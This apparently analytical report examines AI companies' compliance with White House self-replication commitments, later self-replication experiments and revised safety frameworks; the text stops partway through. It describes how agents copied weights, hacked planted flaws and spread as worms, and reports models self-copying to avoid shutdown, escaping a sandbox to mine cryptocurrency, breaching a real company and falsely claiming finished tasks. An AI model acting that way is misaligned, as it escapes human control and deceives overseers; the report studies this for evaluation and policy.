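Wang and colleagues, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording, and applied each one to all 16 signatories, which gave 480 scores. A company received a point if the researchers found public documents from the company showing it had done what the indicator described.

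The researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as model cards, technical reports and safety policies. They then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed, and read the results themselves. They accepted only material that companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators that concerned a specific model, they judged each company on its flagship model, such as o1 for OpenAI and Llama 3.3 for Meta.

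Two of the researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and all four researchers then discussed the other 117. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. Companies earned about half of the available points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers' agreement was roughly midway between that and perfect agreement. They attributed the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments and the varying detail in companies' documents. They also refined their criteria as disagreements came up, which probably made the final scores more consistent but means that they did not fix the criteria in advance.

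The published paper reports an average score of 53.3% in its results section and 54% in its abstract, while the abstract on the journal's website gives 52%. The individual scores listed in the paper average 52.5%. Part of the difference is probably because Palantir's listed total omits all three points for protecting model weights. The August 2025 version by Wang and colleagues, which includes an appendix of reasons, gives Palantir those points because it does not develop frontier models.

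The company scores hardly changed between the August version and the published paper. OpenAI came first in both with 83.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Salesforce rose from 47% to 50%. The published paper lists Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Microsoft at 73.3%. The chart in the August version already showed these figures, rounded, although its text listed Anthropic and Microsoft at 83.3% and Google at 80.0%.

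None of this affects which companies passed on self-replication, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences. Salesforce's red-teaming results are a clearer reason for caution. The appendix credits the company with 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but the chart in the same document gives it no points for either kind.

### Two passes and fourteen failures

Three of the 30 indicators concern red-teaming. According to the August chart, seven companies earned the point for internal red-teaming and eight the point for external red-teaming. The third indicator required "full coverage" of the five subjects listed in the first commitment, one of which is self-replication. Only Anthropic and OpenAI met it. The reasons recorded for the other 14 companies vary a good deal:

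| Company | Reason for no point on coverage | Is self-replication mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No evidence of tests for self-replication or for the effects of system interaction and tool use | Yes |
| Meta | The same two gaps | Yes |
| Microsoft | Its red-teaming framework covers many risks but not autonomy or self-replication | Yes |
| Google | Broad red-teaming, but not of system interaction and tool use | No |
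| Nvidia | Too little on subjects such as CBRN and cyber | No |
| Inflection | CBRN work was growing, but current work did not cover the full range | No |
| IBM | Evaluations of many risks, but no detailed red-teaming regime that covered them all | No |
| Scale AI | Its benchmarks and its work on other developers' models did not count | No |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Palantir, Salesforce, Stability | No relevant evidence | No |

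Because the indicator combines five subjects, it cannot show whether a company complied on any one of them. A company that tested thoroughly for four of the five would get the same zero as one that tested for none. Google and Adobe both scored zero, although Google had published tests of self-proliferation and Adobe's flagship was an image generator. The published paper leaves out the reasons for individual failures, so someone who reads only that version could easily conclude that Google had ignored self-replication.

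Google's failure on tool use is also debatable. Its report on the first Gemini models describes agents attempting tasks relevant to acquiring resources, which requires using tools. The researchers may have wanted something broader, since the White House text mentions control of physical systems. They also judged Google on Gemini 1.0, which was a year old by the end of 2024, although Google was listing Gemini 1.5 among its most advanced models.

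The passes are not much better documented. The reason recorded for Anthropic is that it described red-teaming on national security, CBRN, and trust and safety. That list does not include self-replication or tool use, the two gaps for which Amazon and Meta lost the point. For OpenAI, the recorded reason is full coverage in the external red-teaming section of the o1 system card, without a breakdown by subject.

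Anthropic probably did deserve credit for self-replication. In another appendix row, on reporting safety evaluations, the researchers note that Anthropic published results on autonomous replication and adaptation. They cite the Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum, whose autonomy test involved writing code. The earlier Claude 3 model card would have been much better evidence because it describes attempts at actual replication tasks.

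If self-replication had been a separate indicator, Google would very likely have passed it along with Anthropic and OpenAI, making three passes out of 16. The result for the other large developers would probably not have changed, but some of the evidence for it is weak. For Amazon, the researchers cite a document about its older Titan model, although its flagship was Nova. For Meta, they cite a 2023 policy overview, which predates every Llama 3 model. For Microsoft, they cite PyRIT, a software framework for red-teaming AI systems. A gap in PyRIT suggests where Microsoft's priorities were, but the framework does not record every test the company ran. Meta's zero is the best supported of the three, because the company had told Transformer the same thing.

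### When a test does not apply

The researchers took the coverage indicator's wording from the July 2023 text and applied it to every company, including the eight whose September version asked for attention to the five subjects only "where relevant". Stability therefore received a zero even though its flagship model was an image generator.

The researchers scored watermarking more leniently than self-replication. Companies whose flagship models produced no audio or images generally received the watermarking points automatically, on the grounds that the commitment did not apply to them. This is a large part of why the watermarking average was 92.2%. Under the same rule for self-replication, the researchers would have excused Adobe, Stability and probably Palantir. Cohere and IBM would have been harder to excuse because both trained language models that could run software tools.

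Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model even if it wasn't powerful enough to be covered by the commitments, and acknowledged that other models might be covered too. Microsoft's flagship was Phi-4, a small model that probably fell outside the July commitments, so Microsoft could have scored zero for self-replication without breaking any promise.

The study's recommendations would fix much of this. It recommends that future commitments specify a goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it, and that companies with different roles have different duties. For self-replication, that could mean a defined test for companies that train the most capable language models and no duty for a company that only makes image generators.

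### CBRN as the standard for a safety report

A separate indicator measured whether companies reported their safety evaluations. To earn this point, a company had to publish evaluations of severe risks "such as CBRN and child safety". Results on offensive language or bias were not enough.

Four companies failed this indicator at least partly because they had no results on CBRN or similarly severe risks. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published safety results, but none on CBRN, and Cohere had tested only for toxicity and bias. No company failed for lacking results on self-replication. Amazon and Meta passed based on tests that included CBRN, although the researchers found no evidence that either tested for self-replication.

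The White House text asks companies to report evaluations "in areas such as dangerous capabilities" and does not rank the risks in this way. That phrase covers self-replication at least as well as child safety. The researchers had to choose examples of severe risk, and CBRN was a sensible choice because more companies tested for it. But as a result, a company could get full marks for reporting its safety evaluations without mentioning self-replication. A company could lose a point for failing to test for self-replication on only one indicator, which combined it with four other subjects.

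The scoring may also explain a disagreement with the MIT Technology Review article. Wang and colleagues wrote that their findings largely agreed with Heikkilä's, but Heikkilä had found more progress on red-teaming than on public reporting, and their scores show the reverse. In the August chart, the seven original signatories earned 57% of the points for red-teaming and about 75% of those for public reporting. Much of this gap comes from the coverage indicator, which five of the seven failed. Public reporting included easier points, such as describing what a model can do, which every signatory earned.

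### Counting silence as failure

Wang and colleagues gave a zero both to companies whose documents fell short and to companies for which they found no documents. They accepted that some companies might be keeping a commitment without publishing proof, and noted that, apart from the sixth commitment, on public reporting, companies had not promised to publish this information.

The researchers gave two main reasons for scoring silence as failure anyway. The commitments were public and high-profile, and companies had said they supported transparency, so it was fair to judge them on what they disclosed. Relying only on companies' own publications also treated them all alike, since each could raise its score by publishing more. The researchers thought most companies could reveal more without harming their security, finances or reputation.

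Wang and colleagues had a stronger case on red-teaming than they made, because the first commitment also included a promise to disclose red-teaming procedures. But their disclosure scores do not show whether a company tested for self-replication, since it might have done so in private or shared the results only with a government. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a lasting arrangement for sharing non-public information with the US government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The study had no evidence that the other signatories had a private channel for sharing results.

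A company's silence is hardest to interpret when it is about the security of model weights, which also bears on self-replication. Eleven companies scored zero on this commitment, and none earned all three points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two. Wang and colleagues conceded that complete openness about security could weaken it, but noted that each of the three indicators had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose something.

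Companies' own claims of success are not a good substitute for outside assessment. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers credited only sharing that went beyond public disclosure. They preferred Anthropic's approach of keeping a web page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments. They suggested that future signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment.

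### What companies told the Brennan Center

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories of the White House commitments and of a separate accord on AI and elections. It asked for a statement on each numbered commitment and said it would publish a report in February 2025 on their progress.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated companies only on the elections accord, which 27 companies had signed in Munich in February 2024. The accord's closest equivalent to red-teaming was a promise to assess models for election-related risks. Neither the accord nor the assessment covered self-replication. The Brennan Center accepted companies' claims without checking them and still found many too vague to judge.

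It also published correspondence with companies, and some of the replies deal with the White House commitments. These show what companies chose to mention when somebody asked them about red-teaming in general:

- Amazon (2025) wrote that it had tested its Nova models in-house "across a range of threat domains". It had also worked with other companies on methods for CBRN risks and for models' capacity to deceive. It did not mention self-replication.
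- Google listed work on elections, societal risks and national security under red-teaming, along with a $10 million fund for safety research. It mentioned its evaluations of self-proliferation much further down, under the seventh commitment, on research into societal risks.
- Inflection described internal red-teaming and said it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams" in evaluating its models.
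- Palantir explained that developing foundation models was not a core part of its business and sent a guide to testing software built on language models.
- Microsoft replied only about elections.

Google's reply supports the view that its zero for coverage is misleading, since the company had tests it could cite. The reply also suggests that Google did not consider these tests its way of keeping the red-teaming commitment. Google's answer on red-teaming did not mention them.

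Amazon's reply to the Brennan Center, by contrast, is modest evidence that the company had not tested for self-replication. Amazon sent it four weeks after the cut-off date that Wang and colleagues used, and had every reason to list its most impressive tests. The reply mentioned deception, another subject connected with loss of control, but not self-replication. However, it was only a few paragraphs long, and the Brennan Center had not asked about self-replication by name.

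Inflection's answer is the most surprising, because it had promised external red-teaming 18 months earlier. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 statement in which the company said it commissioned outside experts to red-team its models. In January 2025 it was again only exploring external red-teaming, possibly because most of its original staff had left for Microsoft.

Companies also seem to have been more willing to answer a senator than the Brennan Center. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the companies about the elections accord, and 85% of them gave him some information. Only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. None of the four assessments mentions a similar letter from Congress about self-replication.

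## What self-replication tests found, late 2024 to 2026

Fudan University in Shanghai, the UK government's AI Security Institute, Palisade Research and Anthropic published results from self-replication tests between December 2024 and October 2026. Success rates ranged from zero to more than 80%, partly because models improved and partly because the groups set very different tasks. The tasks differed in what the agent had to copy, how it got onto the new machine, and whether the copy could carry on without the original.

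### Copies on a local machine

In December 2024 the Fudan team reported that two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had made working copies of themselves. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. Neither model refused the instruction. One trial failed because the model accidentally shut down its own process.

The team extended the test to 32 models in March 2025, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The researchers used only open models, because a copy of a closed one would still depend on the developer's servers. To pass, a system had to create a running copy of itself on another machine, with the same functions as the original and no dependence on it. The researchers told the system to copy itself but not how. It had to get through a login, move its files across, install any missing software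 and start both the model and its controlling program. A trial counted as a success if the copy then responded to queries.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. The smallest models to do so had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The paper reports that the success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. But the models at 14 billion came from Microsoft and Alibaba, and those at 123 billion came from the French company Mistral, so they differed in more than size.

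Ten trials per system are also too few to estimate success rates precisely. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may have been able to self-replicate too, since ten attempts can easily miss a low success rate, as in Anthropic's 2023 procedure.

The Fudan team contrasted its results with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had found their models far from self-replicating. It noted that the models it tested ranked well below OpenAI's o1 on public scoreboards. Differences between the tests probably explain why weaker models passed where stronger ones failed. GPT-4o, for example, had to set up a language model on a rented cloud server, whereas the Fudan systems worked between isolated software environments on a single physical server. The programs controlling the models also differed, and Fudan's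 prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and to write down what it understood, what it lacked and what it had learned. The team rightly complained that the companies had not described their own programs in enough detail for anyone to reproduce the tests. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the program.

The main objection to the Fudan result is that it falls well short of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), because the systems were given a machine in advance. The "resource acquisition" stage of the task only required logging in to that machine, not earning money or renting anything, and no one tried to find and remove the copies. However, the commitments mention only copying. The Fudan test fits that wording better than any test a signatory had published by then, and by that standard some freely downloadable models already had the capacity to self-replicate.

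### RepliBench and the missing parts

A month later, in April 2025, the UK institute took nearly the opposite approach. It had changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute that year. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests the parts of autonomous replication separately and never the whole. The researchers adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to trace how failures of components could combine to bring down a system, and arrived at four abilities that a model would need:

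- obtaining its own weights from a controlled environment
- replicating onto new computers
- obtaining the money or computing power to run copies
- persisting there, out of human control, for extended periods

They divided these into 20 families of tasks. The institute's overview gives both 65 and 86 as the number of individual tasks, while the abstract of *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, gives 201. The overview reports tests of seven models but charts only the best five, which may be why the abstract mentions five.

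No model could do everything. In 15 of the 20 task families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest variants, that was true in nine of those families. This measure is generous because, if attempts are independent, a success rate of only about 7% per attempt gives an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. That rate may be enough if a model can keep trying unnoticed, but not if its first failed break-in alerts a security team.

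The models were best at tasks with a well-defined interface, such as choosing a suitable server on a cloud company's website or making a cryptocurrency payment. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, so the institute thought they would need human accomplices to access the ordinary financial system. They also struggled to get past realistic protections around model weights and to set up agents that would keep running reliably. The identity check was probably the obstacle least likely to last, because image generators had already improved since the tests, and the institute expected scores to rise substantially.

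Testing the parts of self-replication separately is better for ruling the ability out than for establishing it. A model that cannot do one necessary part probably cannot replicate, provided that the AI Security Institute's list of parts is right, but a model that can do every part separately may still fail at the whole because errors accumulate. If an agent had a 50% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 6% of the time. The institute did not claim that success on every part would guarantee replication, and it named complete tests in realistic security settings as the next step. It reported a clear upward trend from older models to newer ones.

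### Palisade's break-in tests

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI agents, tested self-replication that required hacking. It built a chain of computers with deliberate security flaws and told agents to replicate along it. An agent had to find a flaw, use it to get credentials, move a model's files onto the compromised machine and start a working copy there, which could then attack the next machine. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Palisade considered this the first research in which a model both exploited a target and replicated itself from start to finish.

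Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports the best-known result, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, told Live Science that success rates had risen within 12 months from 6% for Anthropic's models and from 0% for OpenAI's. The technology site The Decoder puts the older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4 from May 2025, at around 5%. The increase is very large from either starting figure, and it is better evidence than the 81% itself, because even a test that is too easy can show that newer models do much better than older ones.

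Opus and GPT did not copy themselves, however. They had no access to their own weights, so they installed a version of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, instead. Only the Qwen agents copied their own weights, and they succeeded less often. The version with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, and a newer one with 27 billion succeeded in 33%.

An Opus agent that breaks into a machine leaves behind a Qwen agent, which is much less likely to take the next one. Suppose that Opus succeeds 81% of the time, that each Qwen copy succeeds 33% of the time, and that each gets one attempt. The chance of reaching three machines in a row is then about 9% (0.81 × 0.33 × 0.33), compared with 53% if every copy were as good as Opus. Copies that could retry would do better. Palisade also published a simulator that assumes agents would spread as effectively in the real world as they did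 in its tests, but that assumption is disputed.

The experts who spoke to Live Science were skeptical. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the agents had performed "fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks" and that the more realistic worry was criminals using such agents to speed up familiar attacks. Casanova-Mazet called the result "a worm with a planner attached". Watkins's main practical objection was the size of the weights file, which was about 119 gigabytes in Palisade's test. Sending it over a 100-megabit connection takes more than two and a half hours, and that much traffic would stand out on a monitored network. He thought the largest models could not feasibly replicate at all, because of the hardware they need.

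Palisade's figures weaken the objection about size, at least for smaller models. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen did better than the 122-billion-parameter one, and its file would be less than a quarter as large at the same numerical precision. If small models keep improving, an effective replicator may not need to move as much data or find such expensive hardware.

### Anthropic's small-model study

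Anthropic took up this possibility in October 2026. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether small open models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. They concluded that such models might be months away from being able to do so. None of the study's several experiments covered everything in that conclusion.

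In one test, which concerned only hardware, researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. No single box had enough memory for the whole model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. People divided up and installed the model, so the experiment shows that such hardware can run a fairly capable model but not that a model could set this up itself.

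A single box could hold a much smaller model, but that model would be less competent. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tested a 1-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as each of Anthropic's boxes. The model wrote about 13 tokens per second, but it tried to switch on a light that was not on its short list of permitted devices.

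In another experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The agent was a version of Qwen and the model it installed was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI). Some accounts instead describe the 9-billion-parameter model itself as running on those devices. The task tests the ability to work out how to run on an unfamiliar machine, which an ordinary computer worm lacks.

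The test nearest to full replication used an isolated network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The researchers planted an AI-driven worm on one and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. GLM-5.2 too was spreading Llama 3.1 8B rather than its own weights. Smaller open models could do individual steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence.

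Zhou and Freeman also examined whether copies could learn from earlier attempts. When agents built on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen left notes for their successors, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no further training. Access to advice from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did not help, apparently because the small model could not produce useful questions. A worm that kept such notes could improve as it spread, which weakens the assumption that a copy has only the abilities of the original.

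### The forecast and its critics

Zhou and Freeman forecast that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2 on these simplified tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. They thought small replicators that carry their own weights might be possible soon after. Anyone could check this extrapolation within weeks by giving newer small models the same tests.

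The 26-billion-parameter Gemma needed 15 television boxes, so even if the forecast is correct, a replicator of about that size would have to take over a group of devices and coordinate them to run each copy. The network test did not require this coordination, because each machine ran a complete small model by itself. A worm would therefore need either that skill or a much smaller model that was nearly as capable.

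The researchers expected such a replicator to spread slowly, with infections doubling every few days, but to be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off. Even at one doubling every three days, a single infected device would become a million in about two months if nothing intervened. According to 量子位, the researchers estimated that two million television boxes and similar devices, about the number in a real network of hijacked devices called Kimwolf, would together have only as much computing power as roughly 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

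Defenders could stop a worm without finding every copy, because it dies out if each infected device infects fewer than one other on average. Better default passwords and monitoring for unusually large transfers could be enough. Anthropic was less sure of complete success. Its researchers recommended hardening systems but also said people should "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

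Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, rejected the warning outright. He pointed out that Anthropic's own testing software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also noted the missing security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) includes another objection: the model controlling the experiment ran elsewhere.

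The objection about the explicit instruction to spread is weak, because such instructions are normal in a capability evaluation. The absence of a login did simplify the task, which the researchers had acknowledged. According to Saxton, they called the results an upper bound for that reason and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The objection about the controlling model most weakens the claim of self-replication. GLM-5.2 did the difficult work, while the model it left on each machine was far weaker. Cutting the connection to GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread, so this worm did have a central point to shut off. The forecast matters more than the four successes in five trials because a small model as good as GLM-5.2 at these tasks would remove that weakness, since it could both direct the attack and run on the machines it took over.

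### What an instructed test leaves out

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told the agents to replicate or gave them a task that was part of replication. The results therefore concern the agents' ability to replicate and provide little evidence about their propensity to do so. The Fudan team's March 2025 paper is a partial exception. In one scenario, a system working on an unrelated task came across signs that people planned to shut it down, and in at least one trial it copied itself to another machine without being told to. But the researchers had set up the situation, as Apollo Research had in its test of o1, so the result is similarly limited as evidence of how systems behave in ordinary use.

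The AI Security Institute cited similar experiments when it suggested that a lack of ability, more than a lack of motive, might keep models from escaping. Recent incidents give that view mixed support. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes cases in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI got into real systems during security exercises. Both companies' models seemed to be trying to complete the assigned exercise and showed no sign of goals of their own. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, in which an experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Acquiring resources is part of ARA, but the agent is not reported to have copied itself.

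According to the Axios article, one of Anthropic's research models could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. This weakens the objection that agents succeed only against flaws that researchers have planted, although one break-in among 9,000 targets is a far lower rate than any in Palisade's tests. The model did not install a copy of itself there, and so far agents have replicated only in laboratory networks without real defences. An agent that replicated on a real system would also have to keep the copy running while security staff looked for it, and the institute's models had been weak at setting up lasting deployments.

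A model's beliefs about its situation can distort test results in either direction. In RepliBench, some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others skipped steps that seemed unethical. An automatic grader would record these as failures even if the models had the ability. Some models also claimed to have finished tasks on which they had taken no action, which would inflate the score of any test that relied on their own reports. A model that thinks a simulation is harmless may do things in it that it would not knowingly do to a real target, so a test can also overstate its willingness to do them. During part of its run, the Anthropic model that attacked a real company stopped when it realised that the account it had reached had nothing to do with the exercise.

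### What counts as a copy

The table takes the commitments' undefined phrase about models making "copies of themselves" and applies it literally to the experiments that involved actual copying.

| Test | What the agent installed | How it reached the new machine | Did the model copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 and 2025 | Its own weights and controlling program | A login to a machine it was allowed to use | Yes |
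| Palisade, Qwen agents | Its own weights, controlling program and prompt | Planted security flaws | Yes |
| Palisade, Opus and GPT agents | Qwen's weights, with the agent's controlling program and prompt | Planted security flaws | Only if the controlling program counts as the model |
| Anthropic, GLM-5.2 | The weights of Llama 3.1 8B and a controlling program | Access with no login | No, although the worm as a whole spread |

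If "self-replication" is read literally, only the tests of the weaker models count, which excludes the most impressive results. Anthropic could cite Palisade's 81% result as evidence that Opus 4.6 is close to self-replication, but it could also truthfully say that Opus has never copied itself in these tests.

The literal reading also limits who can run the test. Outsiders can test whether an open model copies its own weights, as Fudan and Palisade did, but they can test a closed model this way only if its developer gives them the weights or runs the test for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised to check for self-replication, and only they and the testers they give access to can find out whether their most capable models could copy themselves in this strict sense.

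The commitments do not specify how long a copy must last. Fudan counted a copy as a success once it responded to queries, and Palisade used a similar check. A copy would pass either test even if an administrator deleted it a minute later.

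## Signatories' thresholds and model reports, 2025 and 2026

In 2023, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies each included a risk level that a model could reach by replicating on its own, but by February 2026 neither policy did. Anthropic replaced its replication threshold in October 2024, and OpenAI reclassified replication as a subject for research in April 2025. Both companies now give more weight to whether a model can speed up AI research, though they gave different reasons for the change.

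### OpenAI's split of model autonomy

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework put replication and AI research together under "model autonomy". The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), split that category into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) and long-range autonomy became Research Categories. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

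OpenAI has stricter obligations for Tracked Categories than for Research Categories. For each Tracked Category, it sets thresholds called High and Critical, tests every covered model against them, and will not release a model that reaches High until it has adequate safeguards. It also promised to publish these evaluations with major releases. For Research Categories, OpenAI promised to develop better tests and threat models (accounts of how an ability would lead to harm), and to share summaries of its findings "where feasible". OpenAI could therefore find that a model replicates well and release it without publishing the result.

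The only response OpenAI lists for ARA is to make it a Tracked Category, and its definition of ARA suggests that a model would have to do a great deal before that happened. The model must survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that copied itself onto rented servers and paid for them for a year would not meet the definition unless it also caused harm on that scale.

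The definition applies whether somebody instructs the model or the model acts on its own initiative, so it covers both misuse and loss of control. The July 2023 commitments left open whether both were covered.

It also excludes any replication that uses abilities from the Tracked Categories. If a model spreads by hacking, as in Palisade's tests, OpenAI would treat that as a cybersecurity matter. ARA then covers only routes such as fraud or renting servers with earned money. The exclusion avoids double counting, but it could keep ARA off the tracked list indefinitely, because a model capable of replicating on a large scale would probably hack at some point.

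OpenAI's explanation for the move is brief. It considered the threat models for ARA and long-range autonomy "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that Tracked Categories receive, and thought both might qualify later. A Tracked Category has to meet five criteria:

- a plausible causal route to severe harm
- tests that closely track the potential for that harm
- a harm that meets OpenAI's definition of severe
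- an outcome that nobody could have achieved with the tools of 2021
- harm that is either immediate or impossible to undo

OpenAI did not specify which of these ARA failed, but the weakest point is probably the causal route. It is easy to describe how a model might spread across rented servers, but much harder to explain how the copies would then kill thousands of people without hacking anything or making a weapon. Measurement is a less obvious failure, because OpenAI had published a score on ARA tasks for GPT-4o eight months earlier. ARA almost certainly met the last one, since copies that nobody can find are a good example of harm that is hard to undo.

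Along with replication, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to the Research Categories, partly because fully studying nuclear weapons requires classified information. It also dropped persuasion from the framework. OpenAI planned to consult the US government, which has experts on nuclear risks, but it named no outside body for replication.

In other respects the 2025 framework goes further than the July 2023 commitments. It covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, whereas the commitments covered public releases. Once a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use. One check OpenAI gives as an example is whether a model can get past weakened versions of its security controls. This resembles an early stage of self-replication, in which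 a model has to get out of its developer's environment, but OpenAI does not require the check.

### OpenAI's legal framework and the promised rewrite

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework treats loss of control as a systemic risk, alongside cyber offence, CBRN and harmful manipulation. It defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and describes three tiers of increasingly autonomous and deceptive models.

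OpenAI does not mention copying in any of the three tiers. Its examples for the highest tier include a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which describes much of ARA without using the term. But OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially.

The legal document also covers much smaller disasters, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that spread widely enough to cause $1 billion in damage would meet that test, but the Preparedness Framework's financial threshold for severe harm is more than a hundred times higher.

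In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching thresholds in a framework that mostly dated from 2023.

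OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the company had already made. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had isolated model-written code more tightly and restricted the models' internet access. It was also monitoring all of Astra's work that involved tools, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing that work required. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had not applied such monitoring to every training run that used tools.

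The announcement does not mention replication, but these controls would hinder a model that tried to copy itself out of OpenAI, whether or not anyone had tested if it could. They would not affect copies already running elsewhere. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 still used the three Tracked Categories from April 2025.

### Anthropic's checkpoint

Anthropic dropped replication from the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 2.0, on 15 October 2024, according to the changelog it published with version 3.0. Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*, an online article critical of both companies, wrongly attributes the change to version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

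In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the threshold, which would have automatically triggered the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, with a "checkpoint" for autonomous capabilities. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would do more evaluation and prepare stronger safeguards faster. The changelog lists no change to this weaker measure in the two revisions of 2025, but Anthropic dropped it from the main text in version 3.0, in February 2026. The changelog gives no separate reason for the removal.

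Anthropic explained the October 2024 change by saying that it had set the replication threshold in 2023 partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that replication abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic's explanation justifies dropping the 2023 pass mark better than it justifies having no replication threshold at all. It is a reasonable view of the original test, which had a low pass mark and triggered security rules meant mainly to prevent theft. But if the level was too low, Anthropic could have raised it, and Google DeepMind had published a higher one five months earlier.

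Version 2.0 also replaced the tests that the 2023 policy had specified in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. The change lets Anthropic use better evidence as it becomes available, but outsiders can no longer compare a model's score with a published pass mark.

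### From escape to sabotage

Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in the same revision. It worried that models able to significantly advance AI development could cause rapid, unpredictable progress that outpaced its ability to evaluate new risks. It also thought this ability might be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields. In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and another for dramatically accelerating AI progress.

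Anthropic's view of loss of control had changed by the May 2025 revision. In a note on that revision, Anthropic explained that the threats relevant to the AI research threshold involved AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" and generally did not depend on anyone stealing the model's weights. A model that sabotages its developer from within already has powerful computers and access to research, so it has less need to copy itself onto a rented server, where it would have to earn money and hide. Copies elsewhere would still protect it if the developer noticed and shut it down.

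Version 3.0 has four thresholds:

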